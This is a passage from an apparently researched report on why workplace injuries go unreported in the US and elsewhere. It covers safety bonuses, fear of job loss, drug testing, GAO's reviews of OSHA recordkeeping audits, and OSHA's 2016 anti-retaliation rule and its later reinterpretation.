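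One reasonable argument for a target of zero injuries is that planning for three may seem to accept that three people will get hurt. A manager who takes zero seriously might also investigate every cut, but only if people report them. The target gives managers a reason to want more reports, so that they can prevent the next injury, but also a reason to want fewer, so that they can meet the target this year. The available studies don't show which motive is usually stronger.

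### Discipline, drug tests and the fear of losing a job

Bonuses and fear can discourage the same worker from reporting. BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others in March 2005, had tied workers' bonuses to low injury and illness rates. According to GAO, an independent panel later found that workers there had also feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. A worker with both reasons to keep quiet would not necessarily have known which mattered more.

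Company data on drug testing can help show whether fear of punishment reduces reporting. GAO describes a study by Morantz and Mas (2008) in which injury claims at a large retail chain fell under post-accident drug testing. Workers who expected a test might have used drugs less and had fewer accidents. Or they might have had just as many accidents but reported fewer of them, because a worker who reported even a minor injury could lose their job for having smoked cannabis at the weekend.

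Morantz and Mas could not observe unreported injuries, so they inferred why claims fell from the kinds of claims that disappeared. Drug testing should reduce serious claims as well as minor ones if it prevents accidents caused by drug use, but mainly minor claims if workers are avoiding the test. They found evidence that testing may discourage workers from reporting relatively minor injuries that are easy to hide. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since sobriety might prevent small slips more than accidents with large machines. The results also come from a single retail chain and might differ in a factory with heavier machinery.

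Fear for one's job or career appears to discourage injury reporting in very different workplaces. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites research in Italy and the United States that found underreporting of accidents increased with job insecurity. It also cites a study of the US Army in which soldiers had not reported 49% of their injuries to medical staff. Their most common reasons were fear for their careers and a wish to avoid a "profile," an official restriction on physical activity.

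Kyung and colleagues rate the evidence that fear keeps workers from reporting as moderate and the evidence on safety incentives as low, though they used different rating scales, so the two ratings are not strictly comparable. Still, fear appeared in most of the studies that asked workers for their reasons, while the rating for incentives rested on the carpenters' survey alone. Workers also usually know whether they are afraid, even if they cannot tell how much fear affects their reporting.

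The British Columbia survey gives some idea of how much fear of trouble and pressure from employers reduce claims. About 404 of the 699 workers had lost at least two days of work, and 187 of these had applied for compensation. Of the 217 who hadn't, 26 said they thought they would get into trouble or that their employer had pressured them. If all 26 had applied, claims in this group would have risen by 14%, from 187 to 213. Far more of the 217, about 87, didn't know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply.

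Ignorance therefore accounted for more of the missing claims than fear did, but fear can change faster. If a group of workers like this one were unafraid one year and afraid the next, their claims would drop from 213 to 187, or by 12%, with no change in injuries. A safety manager could easily present that drop as an improvement. The figure is rough, since workers could give more than one reason and some of their claims might have failed. It also covers only people who lost at least two days, and fear probably deters a larger share of people with minor injuries.

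IWH also describes a check that did not depend on workers' memories. Reviewers examined 601 claims for lost time that workers had abandoned or that the compensation board had suspended or rejected. In 2.3% to 8.3% of them, the reviewers found signs in the documents that the employer may have suppressed the claim, for example because the worker had missed work and seen a doctor but the employer had never sent in its form. An employer can fail to send a form for innocent reasons, so these are not proven cases. The sample also could not include workers whose employers had persuaded them never to file.

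Workers may fear reporting even when they generally feel free to do it. A 2023 survey for the Commissioner for Resources Safety and Health's *The state of safety reporting culture in Queensland's mining industry* (2024) drew 7,821 responses from mine and quarry workers. About 89% or more said their leaders always or usually encouraged people to report near misses and high-potential incidents. Yet fear of reporting was among the three most common topics, each with between 431 and 586 mentions, when respondents were asked what one change would most improve reporting at their site. One respondent quoted in AMSJ's *Qld mine employees fear 'losing their jobs' for speaking up says report* wrote that as long as workers could lose their jobs, "they will report as little as possible."

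The two results are compatible, since a manager can ask for reports and still look for someone to blame. It is harder to say how common fear is, because frightened workers may have avoided the survey, even though many could fill it in during their shifts and employers could not see the raw data. Workers with a grievance may also have been keener than others to write comments. Fear was not the only obstacle, as 28% of respondents found the reporting process complex, unclear or time-consuming, and 32% thought senior leaders gave too little feedback on safety concerns.

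Pressure to produce can discourage reporting, much as fear of punishment does. At Queensland's Grosvenor mine, 400 labor-hire workers could earn up to A$4,000 extra a month, depending on how far the mining equipment advanced, according to Mining Monthly's *Threat of bonus deductions could have impacted safety at Grosvenor*. If a worker reports a hazard and the machine has to stop, everyone in the crew may lose money, so a bonus scheme can have this effect without mentioning injuries. In the Queensland survey, 29% of respondents said that workers did not have enough time or resources to work safely.

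A methane explosion at the Grosvenor mine in May 2020 seriously burned five workers. The official inquiry found no cogent evidence that contractors and labor-hire workers faced reprisals for raising safety concerns (Martin and Clough, 2021, *Report Part II*). But many in the industry believed these workers could lose their jobs for speaking up. InQueensland's *Inquiry scathing of Grosvenor mine and 'unacceptable level of risk'* (2021) quotes the inquiry's view that this belief itself creates a risk that workers will not always raise concerns. Boone and van Ours made the same point about workers who fear a layoff.

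This makes retaliation difficult to measure from official cases. If workers are too afraid to report injuries, the employer has nobody to punish and no case arises. Weak enforcement hides the problem further. Suppressing compensation claims is illegal in British Columbia, but MacLeod (2025) reports in *WorkSafeBC Failures Major Embarrassment Report* that Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of the province's Workers' Compensation Appeal Tribunal, found enforcement "virtually non-existent." An employer there could therefore have no recorded violations even if its workers are afraid to report minor injuries.

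## What did the US Government Accountability Office find?

GAO found good reasons to distrust employers' injury logs, but it did not measure how many injuries they omitted or how much of the fall in the recorded rate came from underreporting. For its first main report on the subject, in 2009, GAO looked at how OSHA checked the logs and asked doctors and nurses who treat injured workers what they had seen. For the second, in 2012, it asked manufacturers about bonuses, discipline and drug tests, and reviewed the research on whether these discourage reporting.

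### Why Congress asked

The 2009 report grew out of a political argument about whether American workplaces were getting safer. *Hidden Tragedy* (2008) records a hearing that the House Committee on Education and Labor held that June. The committee's chairman, George Miller, complained that Labor Department officials cited falling injury numbers every time they appeared before Congress. He thought the numbers were badly wrong, because employers who reported fewer injuries could expect fewer inspections and lower insurance premiums. He described poultry workers with shattered ankles and serious knife cuts whose injuries, according to the *Charlotte Observer*, never reached the company's logs. Steelworkers called hiding an injured hand from a manager "bloody pocket syndrome." The senior Republican, Howard McKeon, warned against drawing broad conclusions from cases that nobody had fully investigated.

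Miller and three other Democrats in the House and Senate then asked GAO to look into the records. In its earlier work on them, from 1987 and 1988, GAO reported that about a quarter of the employers in two studies had under-recorded injuries or illnesses, but that there was no reliable national estimate.

OSHA officials told GAO that the recorded rate had fallen because employers had made work safer and because the country had almost 24% fewer manufacturing jobs than in 1998. They also pointed to similar declines abroad. A shift away from factory work reduces the true injury rate without making any factory safer. According to ProgramBusiness' *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks*, GAO concluded that OSHA could do more to verify the falling numbers, but did not determine that they were flawed.

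### How OSHA audited the logs

Each year OSHA collected injury summaries from about 80,000 of the roughly 130,000 larger worksites in industries it considered especially hazardous. It then audited the logs of about 250 worksites, chosen to represent the 130,000. That may be enough to estimate how accurate the logs are overall, but an employer who left out injuries had little reason to fear an audit, since at that pace OSHA would need 520 years to visit every worksite once.

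The inspector picked a random sample of workers and compared the log with their medical records, compensation claims, accident reports and absence records. The employer supplied all of these documents. A consulting firm analyzed the audits of the 2003 to 2005 logs and found the logs more than 90% accurate. OSHA cited this result to justify using the data.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a check of the employer's files can miss injuries that workers never reported. Suppose workers at a plant suffer 100 recordable injuries and tell the employer about 50, and the clerk logs 46 of those. An inspector who relies on the employer's files might find 46 of 50 cases in the log and call it 92% accurate, although 54 injuries are missing. Unexplained absences might lead the inspector to a few of the missing injuries, but not to those that caused no time off work.

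OSHA did not require inspectors to interview workers, although interviews were the only part of the audit that did not depend on the employer. Inspectors interviewed workers in about half of the 753 audits that GAO examined. In 72% of the audits with interviews, they spoke to fewer workers than the audit procedures recommended, so they interviewed the recommended number in only about one in seven of all the audits.

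The interviews also came late, because OSHA took a year to collect the summaries and up to nine more months to carry out the audits. If a worker cut a hand in January 2007, an inspector might not ask about it until the summer or fall of 2009. By then many workers had left, and those who stayed might have forgotten a minor injury. Some inspectors said they rarely learned of unrecorded injuries from interviews. Workers who did remember might hesitate to tell a government inspector about an injury they had been afraid to mention to their supervisor.

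OSHA never audited some dangerous workplaces because it had not updated its list of hazardous industries since 2002. GAO identified eight industries that the list should have included, such as amusement parks and industrial laundries.

GAO recommended that OSHA interview workers in every audit and find substitutes for those who were unavailable, shorten the delay, update the list of industries, and give employers more training in what to record. OSHA agreed to all four recommendations. It suspended the ordinary audits for a year and ran the special program of recordkeeping inspections that began in 2009. Inspectors in that program had to interview workers but did not have to find substitutes. The program expired in February 2012, and GAO closed the recommendation on interviews as not implemented. It counted the other three as implemented.

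By October 2011, inspectors in the special program had visited 264 worksites. According to GAO, almost half of those worksites had made errors that would have affected the rate OSHA used to choose workplaces for inspection. The most common errors were fairly minor, such as recording the wrong number of days away from work. The earlier figure of more than 90% is compatible with this finding because it was a share of cases, not worksites. An employer that logs 19 of its 20 cases is 95% accurate but still counts as a worksite with an error. OSHA had not chosen a representative sample of worksites, so the results are weak evidence about employers in general.

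### What doctors and nurses had seen

Doctors and nurses can observe decisions about how to treat an injury, which auditors usually cannot. GAO surveyed a random sample of 1,131 occupational physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners about 2008, and 504 (45%) completed the questionnaire. The survey's estimates have a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points.

GAO estimated that 53% of health practitioners had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries or illnesses, and 47% had felt it from workers. More than a third said that officials or workers had asked them to give inadequate treatment so that an injury would stay off the log. One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until someone would certify that the injury needed only first aid.

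Two-thirds of practitioners (67%) had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury, and 46% thought this fear had at least a minor effect on the accuracy of employers' records. Most (72%) said safety incentive programs motivated people to work safely, and more than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes avoided reporting injuries because of these programs.

The low response rate may be only a minor weakness. GAO's contractor asked 64 people why they had not taken part, and 53 gave reasons that suggested the survey did not apply to them, such as retirement. Practitioners who replied at once and those who replied only after reminders gave similar answers.

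A bigger problem is that the survey counted practitioners, not injuries. Most respondents had treated more than 100 workers that year. If the 53% had each felt pressure over one patient in 200, it would have affected about 0.3% of patients, compared with about 11% if they had felt it over one patient in five. Practitioners could also refuse a request to use adhesive strips instead of stitches, so the request did not necessarily keep the case off the log. On the other hand, the survey missed injured workers who did not seek treatment.

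GAO also found that 61% of practitioners who had felt pressure from workers knew of an incentive program at a worksite whose workers they treated, compared with 41% of those who had not. Incentive programs may lead workers to hide injuries, but the gap could also arise because practitioners who serve many worksites are more likely to come across both an incentive program and a worker who wants an injury kept quiet.

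This alone could produce a large difference. Suppose each worksite has a 20% chance of having a bonus and, independently, a 20% chance of having a worker who pressures the practitioner. Half of practitioners serve one worksite and half serve 10. In this example, bonuses have no effect on pressure, yet 77% of the practitioners who felt pressure would know of a bonus, compared with 28% of the others. The difference GAO found is smaller, so it is weak evidence about whether bonuses lead to pressure.

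The survey shows that people who treated injured workers across the country, in many kinds of workplaces, were familiar with pressure to keep injuries off the log. This pressure could explain a falling rate only if it was growing, which a survey covering a single year cannot show.

### How common the bonuses were

For its 2012 report, GAO wrote to a random sample of 1,000 manufacturing worksites with at least 11 employees and received 663 replies, a weighted response rate of 62%. The table shows its estimates for 2010.

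| Program or policy | Share of manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Rate-based incentive | 22% |
| Behavior-based incentive | 14% |
| Either kind of incentive | 25% |
| Discipline for unsafe behavior | 69% |
| Drug or alcohol tests after an incident | 56% |
| At least one of these | 75% |

Nearly three-quarters of the manufacturers with rate-based incentives rewarded workers for having no reported injuries. Judging from the figures, about 11% of manufacturers, or roughly half of those with rate-based incentives, also rewarded safe behavior. Rate-based incentives were much more common at worksites with 250 or more workers (45%) than at those with fewer than 50 (13%), so the share of manufacturing workers who could lose a bonus over a reported injury was probably higher than the 22% of manufacturers that had these incentives.

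Only an estimated 0.3% of manufacturers had a rate-based incentive and none of the other policies. This helps explain why researchers have struggled to isolate the effect of a bonus. A plant with a bonus probably also disciplines workers for unsafe behavior or tests them for drugs after an accident. If it records fewer injuries than a plant without a bonus, any of these policies could be keeping workers from reporting injuries such as a cut hand. Discipline for unsafe behavior need not discourage reporting, though, if supervisors warn everyone they see without gloves rather than only the workers who report cuts.

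GAO found little research that could distinguish these effects. It searched more than 600 study abstracts and kept 26 studies that met its standards. Six of these examined safety incentives, and only two tested whether the incentives affected reporting. Both found no relationship, but one covered only behavior-based incentives, so the evidence of no link between rate-based bonuses and reporting comes only from Geiger Brown and colleagues' survey of nurses.

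GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials from universities, unions, employers' groups and government agencies. Several thought that rate-based incentives could discourage reporting. The interviewees knew the subject well, but GAO had not chosen them at random, and they were describing a risk rather than measuring it. Some said that researchers could not measure this risk properly without workers' medical records.

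The studies offered somewhat more evidence that management in general affects reporting. Three of the four that looked at safety culture found that workers were more likely to report injuries where the culture was good, although two of the three shared an author. GAO concluded that the same bonus might suppress reports at one plant and have no effect at another.

### What GAO wanted OSHA to do about bonuses

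GAO had a reasonable case for acting even without proof that bonuses suppressed reports. OSHA ran voluntary programs that exempted employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. A worksite could stay in the largest program only if its injury rate was below its industry's average in at least one of the past three years. A bonus that led workers to hide injuries could help a dangerous worksite qualify.

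OSHA had already banned rate-based incentives in that program in June 2011. One regional office estimated that almost 20% of its participants were breaking the new policy. But OSHA had no such policy for a similar program aimed at small employers, and its manual for inspectors did not mention incentives. In the special program of recordkeeping inspections, inspectors could treat a violation as willful, with a larger fine, if a safety incentive had contributed to it. OSHA had not told them how to decide this, and an official in one area office said an incentive would not change the penalty.

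GAO recommended that OSHA extend the ban to all of its voluntary programs and add guidance on incentives and safety culture to the manual. According to GAO, OSHA agreed and did both, though it took until September 2013 to change the program for small employers and until October 2015 to update the manual. The ban applied only to employers in the voluntary programs, but OSHA addressed employers more generally in a 2016 rule.

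### Falling rates in meat and poultry plants

GAO returned to the subject in 2016 with a report on meat and poultry plants. It found that the recorded rate there had fallen from 9.8 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2004 to 5.7 in 2013, a 42% drop similar to the decline in manufacturing as a whole. Workers still faced many of the hazards GAO had described in 2005. Some injuries might also have gone unreported because workers feared losing their jobs or employers wanted to avoid costs.

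Bonuses alone probably could not explain a fall of that size. Suppose 45% of plants, the share GAO found among large manufacturers, introduced a rate-based bonus during those years, and half the injuries at these plants then went unreported. If all the plants were equally dangerous, the recorded rate would have fallen by about 23%. Fear of dismissal could account for some of the rest, but only if workers had become more afraid.

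Official figures for the meat industry can also miss injuries that employers have logged. Many plants hire contractors to clean their machines, and the statistics may count those cleaners' injuries under another industry. OSHA has since begun collecting detailed logs electronically from plants with 100 or more employees, and the Labor Department has used them to identify nearly 800 injuries and illnesses among sanitation workers in 2023 and 2024.

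### Fewer citations and missing summaries

In 2021 GAO examined OSHA's enforcement figures and counted 35,751 recordkeeping violations that OSHA had cited over 15 years, 65% of them in the first half of the period. The number of inspections that uncovered five or more violations fell from 454 to 29. As with the falling injury rate, these declines could be mistaken for a real improvement, in this case in how honestly employers kept records.

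But in April 2012, a federal appeals court cut the time OSHA had to cite an employer for failing to log an injury. The limit fell from about five and a half years after the employer should have logged it to six months. If an inspector finds a four-month-old injury missing from the log and needs three months to finish the case, OSHA can no longer issue a citation. OSHA staff named the ruling as a main reason for the decline, so the number of citations is weak evidence of whether records improved.

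Many employers also never sent OSHA the annual summaries that it uses to choose workplaces for inspection. GAO estimated that employers filed them for only 35% of the establishments that met the criteria in 2016, 42% in 2017 and 46% in 2018. Some did not know about the requirement, while others may have chosen not to file because they knew a high rate could lead to an inspection. When OSHA first checked, it identified almost 239,000 possible non-filers and put 750 of them on its inspection list. The list also had 2,176 workplaces with high rates and 96 with suspiciously low ones. In fiscal year 2019, inspectors visited 727 of the roughly 3,000 workplaces on the list.

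GAO recommended that OSHA review how it dealt with non-filers. OSHA tripled the number of reminder postcards it sent, and citations for failing to file rose from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022, according to GAO. That is still few compared with the roughly 247,000 summaries that GAO's estimates imply were missing for 2018 alone. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that the Labor Department's inspector general later found that 59% of establishments had failed to file between 2016 and 2020. OSHA also lost more than 100 inspectors between February 2024 and June 2025.

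The missing summaries make it harder for OSHA to find dangerous workplaces, but they do not directly lower the national injury rate, which comes from a separate Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. That rate reached a 20-year low of 2.3 cases per 100 workers in private industry in 2024 (Mehta, 2026). An employer that never files with OSHA may still answer the bureau's survey, but both sets of figures come from the same log, so an injury that a worker never mentions is missing from both.

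## How has OSHA tried to protect people who report injuries?

OSHA has tried to get more injuries recorded by making it safer for workers to report them. Employers may not punish workers for reporting injuries, and from 2012 to 2018 OSHA warned that taking away a bonus for staying injury-free could count as punishment. Since 2018 it has allowed such bonuses if employers take precautions. There is little evidence on whether these measures have led more workers to report injuries.

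### A complaint within 30 days

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to fire or otherwise discriminate against workers for using their rights under the Act. OSHA counts reporting a work injury among those rights. A worker who suffers retaliation has 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, and OSHA then investigates. If the complaint has merit and the employer will not settle, the department can sue in federal court for reinstatement and back pay. Workers cannot bring a section 11(c) case themselves, although some can sue under state law.

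Suppose a worker reports a cut hand on March 1, and on March 3 the supervisor suspends them for three days without pay. The worker has until April 2 to complain to OSHA. The suspension might cost them $600 in lost pay, and they may still want to stay on good terms with the supervisor. OSHA can keep a worker's name from the employer when the complaint is about a hazard, but not when it is about retaliation, because the employer has to answer the specific charge. A worker who was nervous about reporting a cut therefore has to make a second, much more hostile report.

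The suspension may also frighten the rest of the crew out of reporting injuries. Even if the suspended worker receives $600 in back pay a year later, colleagues may remember the suspension better than the payment.

The Labor Department has used section 11(c) in cases about ordinary injury reports. In 2014 it sued Ohio Bell, a subsidiary of AT&T, for suspending 13 workers without pay after they reported injuries. It has also sued the US Postal Service several times for dismissing new employees who reported injuries during their probation. Workers on probation have particular reason not to report injuries, because an employer can dismiss them with little explanation.

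Employers can also apply pressure before there is any report. Law360's *DOL Says Beekeeper Underpaid, Endangered H-2A Workers* describes a suit in which the Labor Department accuses a beekeeping business of pressuring an employee to conceal an injury in which he nearly lost a finger. The department also alleges that the business underpaid workers on H-2A visas, which are for temporary farm work, and housed them in a rat-infested trailer. Workers whose visas tie them to one employer have a lot to lose by complaining.

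### What OSHA told its investigators in 2012

In March 2012 Richard Fairfax, a senior OSHA official, sent the agency's regional offices a memo on company policies that could discourage reporting. The memo explained when OSHA might treat a bonus or a disciplinary rule as retaliation, but it did not change the law.

Fairfax considered it a clear violation for an employer to discipline every injured worker regardless of fault, because this punished workers simply for being injured and reporting it. He also warned against punishing workers for reporting late if they had not known they were hurt.

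Discipline for breaking a safety rule is harder to judge, because employers have good reasons to enforce such rules. Fairfax told investigators to check whether the employer punished uninjured workers for the same behavior, and to be suspicious of vague rules such as "work carefully," since a supervisor can accuse almost anyone who gets hurt of breaking them.

Fairfax's examples of troubling incentives included a prize draw open only to uninjured workers and a team bonus paid only if nobody got hurt. He wrote that such a program could be unlawful discrimination, and could also break the recordkeeping rules if the reward was large enough to dissuade reasonable workers from reporting. OSHA had banned rate-based incentives in its largest voluntary program the year before, but the memorandum extended the concern to employers in general.

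A practical weakness of the memorandum was that OSHA still needed a worker to complain within 30 days to bring a retaliation case, and workers who lose a bonus may blame the colleague who reported the injury rather than the employer who designed the scheme.

### Why publishing the data called for a safeguard

OSHA's next attempt began as a plan to publish injury records. In November 2013 it proposed that larger employers, and smaller ones in certain industries, send in their records electronically so it could post the data online. OSHA hoped employers would make their workplaces safer if customers, job applicants and competitors could see how many people got hurt there.

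Some evidence suggests that publicity can improve workplace safety. The economist Matthew Johnson (2020) studied OSHA's press releases about employers that had violated safety rules. He found that other workplaces then complied better and had fewer injuries, and estimated that each press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. But inspectors had discovered those violations, so employers could not have avoided the publicity by leaving injuries out of their own logs.

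Employers can avoid bad publicity about injury rates by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. A warehouse with 100 full-time workers and two recordable injuries has a rate of 2.0. If one more worker needs stitches, the rate rises to 3.0. Once rates are published, anyone can see that increase, not just customers who ask for the rate.

The risk of a fine would do little to offset this. At the rate of the ordinary audits that GAO examined, a large worksite in a hazardous industry had about a 0.19% chance of being audited in a given year (250 ÷ 130,000). The maximum fine for most violations was $12,471 in late 2016. Even if every audit found the hidden injury, an employer's expected fine for hiding it would be at most about $24, or about $240 under the tenfold maximum for willful violations. A $50,000 contract would matter far more to many managers.

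Several people who commented on the proposal warned that publication would lead employers to suppress reports. In response, OSHA asked for comments in August 2014 on adding protections for workers. The final rule, published in May 2016, contained both the electronic reporting requirements and the protections.

### The protections in the 2016 rule

The rule requires employers to set up a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries and to tell every worker how to use it. A procedure is unreasonable if it would discourage a reasonable worker from reporting accurately. For example, if someone with a cut hand had to drive 40 miles to headquarters and fill in a 12-page form by the end of the shift, the procedure would probably be unreasonable even if nobody had ever been punished for missing the deadline.

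Employers must also tell workers that they have a right to report injuries and that retaliation is illegal. This could help workers who do not know they are supposed to report, such as many of the Las Vegas hotel cleaners in the study Moore and colleagues cite. It probably helps less with people who know their rights but doubt anyone will enforce them.

The most disputed part of the rule, 29 CFR 1904.35(b)(1)(iv), forbids employers from firing or discriminating against workers for reporting an injury. Section 11(c) already prohibited this, but OSHA can enforce the rule as it does its other regulations, by issuing a citation with a fine and an order to correct the violation. It does not need a complaint from the worker, and the deadline is six months rather than 30 days. In the example of the worker suspended on March 3, an inspector could still cite the employer in August.

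This makes the most difference when the employer has put its policy in writing. An inspector who visits a plant for another reason might notice a poster promising a bonus to every crew without a recordable injury, then check the injury log and the payroll to see who lost the bonus. If a supervisor has only made threats in private, the inspector still depends on a worker who is willing to talk.

### A lost prize, a late report and a drug test

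In the earlier example, each member of a crew of 20 will receive $500 if nobody has a recordable injury all year. If one of them reports a cut that needs four stitches and the employer cancels the bonus, this would probably violate the rule as OSHA explained it in 2016, because the employer took away a benefit in response to a report. It would be a violation even if the employer had meant the bonus to promote safety.

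The employer could still have paid the $500 for wearing gloves, attending training or pointing out hazards. It could also have withheld the money from the injured worker for not wearing gloves, as long as it did the same to uninjured workers who broke the rule. These incentives are behavior-based rather than rate-based, but a worker could still lose the reward if an injury report revealed that the worker was not wearing gloves.

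Late reporting is a more difficult issue, because employers need to hear about injuries quickly to fix hazards, but some injuries do not seem worth reporting until they get worse. In 2016 the Labor Department sued U.S. Steel under section 11(c) for suspending two workers without pay because they had not reported their injuries immediately. One had pulled a splinter out of his thumb and reported it only when his hand became swollen. The company later agreed to drop its immediate-reporting policy.

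A rule that required workers to report every splinter at once could discourage reporting, because a worker who missed the deadline would be suspended for reporting late but not for saying nothing. OSHA therefore expects employers to count the deadline from when a worker realizes, or reasonably should realize, that there is an injury to report. An employer can still discipline someone who knew about a serious injury for a week and had no good reason for not reporting it.

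In 2016 OSHA objected to drug testing everyone who reported an injury, though its rule did not ban tests after accidents. It said employers should test only where drug use was likely to have contributed and where the test could identify impairment. An employer learns almost nothing about the cause by testing someone who reports a bee sting or a strain from years of repetitive work. A standard urine test for cannabis can also be positive days or weeks after use, when the worker is sober.

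By contrast, if a crane drops its load and injures someone on the ground, the employer has good reason to test the crane operator. Testing only the injured person would look more like a penalty for getting hurt. OSHA also accepted tests that other laws required, such as those for truck drivers.

### The challenge in Texas

In July 2016 a group of business associations, including the National Association of Manufacturers and Associated Builders and Contractors, asked a federal court in Texas to block the rule's restrictions on incentives and drug tests. They argued that Congress had already decided how to deal with retaliation when it wrote section 11(c). Under that section, a worker had to complain within 30 days, and the Labor Department had to prove its case to a federal judge. They said the rule would let OSHA punish the same conduct with an administrative fine, without a worker's complaint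 and with more time to act.

OSHA replied that the Act also requires the Labor Department to write regulations that ensure accurate injury records. Employers cannot keep accurate records if their workers are afraid to report, so on this view the ban was a recordkeeping rule, even though it covered some of the same conduct as section 11(c). Both arguments are plausible. The 30-day limit would mean less if OSHA could always ignore it, and employers could undermine their duty to keep accurate logs by scaring workers out of reporting injuries.

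The associations also objected that OSHA had not shown that bonuses and drug tests reduced reporting. They believed these programs prevented accidents and that workers would get hurt without them. Their objection was reasonable for bonuses, because GAO had found little evidence about their effect. OSHA relied more on surveys, workers' accounts and the obvious incentive to stay silent. It also stressed that it had banned these practices only when employers used them to penalize people for reporting.

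OSHA had postponed enforcement twice, most recently to December 1, 2016. On November 28, Judge Sam Lindsay refused to issue a preliminary injunction because the associations had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. He did not decide whether OSHA had the authority to make the rule. OSHA may now be more likely to lose on that question, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

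### How the 2018 memorandum changed the treatment of bonuses

OSHA enforced its original interpretation for less than two years. In October 2018, under the Trump administration, it left the text of the rule unchanged but issued a memorandum stating that the rule did not prohibit safety incentive programs or drug tests after accidents. Under the memorandum, an employer would break the rule only if it acted to penalize a worker for reporting rather than to promote safety.

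Under the new interpretation, the employer of the 20-person crew can cancel the $500 bonuses after one report if it has taken adequate precautions to make workers feel free to report. OSHA said that a statement encouraging people to report might not be enough, particularly if they could lose a substantial reward. It suggested that employers also reward workers for identifying hazards, train everyone in their right to report, or measure whether workers are willing to report.

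The change affected many employers because rate-based incentives are common, especially among large manufacturers. Under the 2016 interpretation, many of them would have had to redesign their programs or risk a citation the first time they withheld a reward. The 2018 interpretation let them keep the programs and add some training.

Training may do little about the pressure that a shared bonus creates. A trainer can assure the injured worker that the supervisor will not retaliate, but cannot stop 19 colleagues from being angry about their Christmas money. A $50 reward for pointing out the sharp edge would not do much to offset that pressure either.

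Measuring workers' willingness to report is a more promising precaution. An employer could survey its workers anonymously before introducing a bonus and again six months later, asking whether they had been injured and whether they had told anyone. If the share of injuries they reported fell from 70% to 40%, the employer would know that the bonus was distorting its records. But some managers would not want to pay for evidence that their falling accident rate was misleading.

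OSHA had some justification for not prohibiting bonuses, given how weak the evidence against them was. The 2018 memorandum also has a sensible rule for drug tests. An employer that tests to find out what caused an accident should test everyone whose conduct could have contributed, not only those who reported injuries. The injured worker then has less reason to think the test is a punishment. The memorandum is weaker on bonuses because "adequate precautions" is so vague that an employer and an inspector could easily disagree about whether a half-hour course is enough. The Biden administration left the memorandum in place.

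### Electronic reporting since 2016

OSHA changed its electronic reporting requirements in 2019 and 2023 without repealing the ban on retaliation. The 2016 rule required workplaces with 250 or more employees to submit the detailed log and individual incident reports as well as the annual summary. OSHA dropped the requirement for the detailed records in 2019, citing the risk to workers' privacy. In 2023 it restored a version of that requirement for workplaces with 100 or more employees in designated industries.

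OSHA tried to get around the appeals court ruling that gave it only six months to cite an employer for an unrecorded injury. It issued a rule describing the duty to record an injury as one that continued for five years. Congress struck down the rule in 2017, and the law it used prevents OSHA from issuing a substantially similar one without new legislation. OSHA can now demand more detailed records from some employers than it could in 2019, but it still has little time to penalize them for omissions.

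These filing requirements remained in force in December 2026. Employers in Michigan, which runs its own OSHA-approved program, had until March 2, 2027, to submit their 2026 data. Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online* (2026) describes a Michigan company, Triangle Associates, that kept its 2021 summary on paper instead of submitting it online. The state fined it $600, and a judge upheld the penalty in May 2025. Nothing suggests the company was hiding anything, but an employer with a high injury rate might reasonably prefer a $600 fine to an inspection, or to having its customers look up its rate.

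Many employers have been able to avoid even publication by not filing. *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that, according to the Labor Department's inspector general, OSHA could not tell whether a particular workplace was required to file, so it could not remind the right employers or effectively cite those that failed to. Publication may therefore put the most pressure on employers that file accurately, while some of their competitors are missing from the data.

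### The Amazon citations

In its best-known recordkeeping case of recent years, OSHA cited Amazon in December 2022 for 14 violations at six warehouses in five states. According to OSHA, Amazon had failed to record some injuries, recorded others late or in the wrong category, and not given inspectors certain records on time. Amazon described the violations as minor. The case did not involve the ban on retaliating against workers who report injuries.

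OSHA classified them as "other than serious" and proposed fines totaling $29,008, or about $2,070 each. Amazon's sales that year were about $514 billion, so it took in the amount of the fines roughly every two seconds. The inspection and the bad publicity probably cost it more than the fines. In December 2024, Amazon reached a corporate-wide settlement with OSHA that dealt with ergonomic hazards, such as heavy lifting, and included a $145,000 penalty.

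The citations show that inspectors can detect errors in a large company's logs, at least when they visit several of its sites and compare the logs with other records. Such errors are not unusual, as Reilly and colleagues cite research in Washington State in which 90% of employers failed to record injuries correctly for the national survey. The citations provide little evidence of whether Amazon's workers felt free to report injuries.

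### Did more workers report?

No published study appears to have measured how the 2016 protections affected reporting. The national injury rate does not show their effect either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 2.9 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2016 and 2.8 in each of the next three years. If the protections had no effect, the flat rate would suggest that workplaces were not getting safer. But if the share of injuries recorded had risen from 50% to 55% between 2017 and 2019, the same flat rate would mean that actual injuries per worker had fallen by about 9%.

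Other things being equal, an effective rule against retaliation should raise the recorded injury rate, so OSHA could appear to be failing while its policy was working.

The timing makes the ban's effect especially hard to isolate. OSHA began enforcing the ban in December 2016 and relaxed its position on bonuses 22 months later. During that period, larger employers also had to start filing electronically, which might have led some to keep better records and others to hide more injuries. About half of the states run their own programs, so a study could compare states that adopted the protections at different times. It would need a count of injuries that did not come from employers' logs.

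In July 2026, OSHA reminded workers and employers that federal whistleblower laws help protect people who report safety concerns, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *National Whistleblower Day Highlights Worker Protections Against Retaliation* (2026). However, the 2018 memorandum still allows an employer to withhold a $500 bonus from a worker who reports a cut hand, if the employer has taken enough precautions.

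## How can a real fall in accidents be told from a fall in reporting?

Researchers cannot tell from the recorded rate alone whether accidents or reporting fell. They can also compare minor injuries with ones that are harder to hide, study periods when workers had more reason not to report injuries, or check employers' figures against records that employers do not control. Each method can mislead, mostly because factors that affect reporting often affect safety too.

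### A recorded fall of 50% and a real fall of 20%

Suppose a manufacturer's recordable rate falls from 4.0 to 2.0 over 10 years. At the start, 80% of recordable injuries reached the log, but by the end only 50% did. Dividing each recorded rate by the reporting probability gives the true rate:

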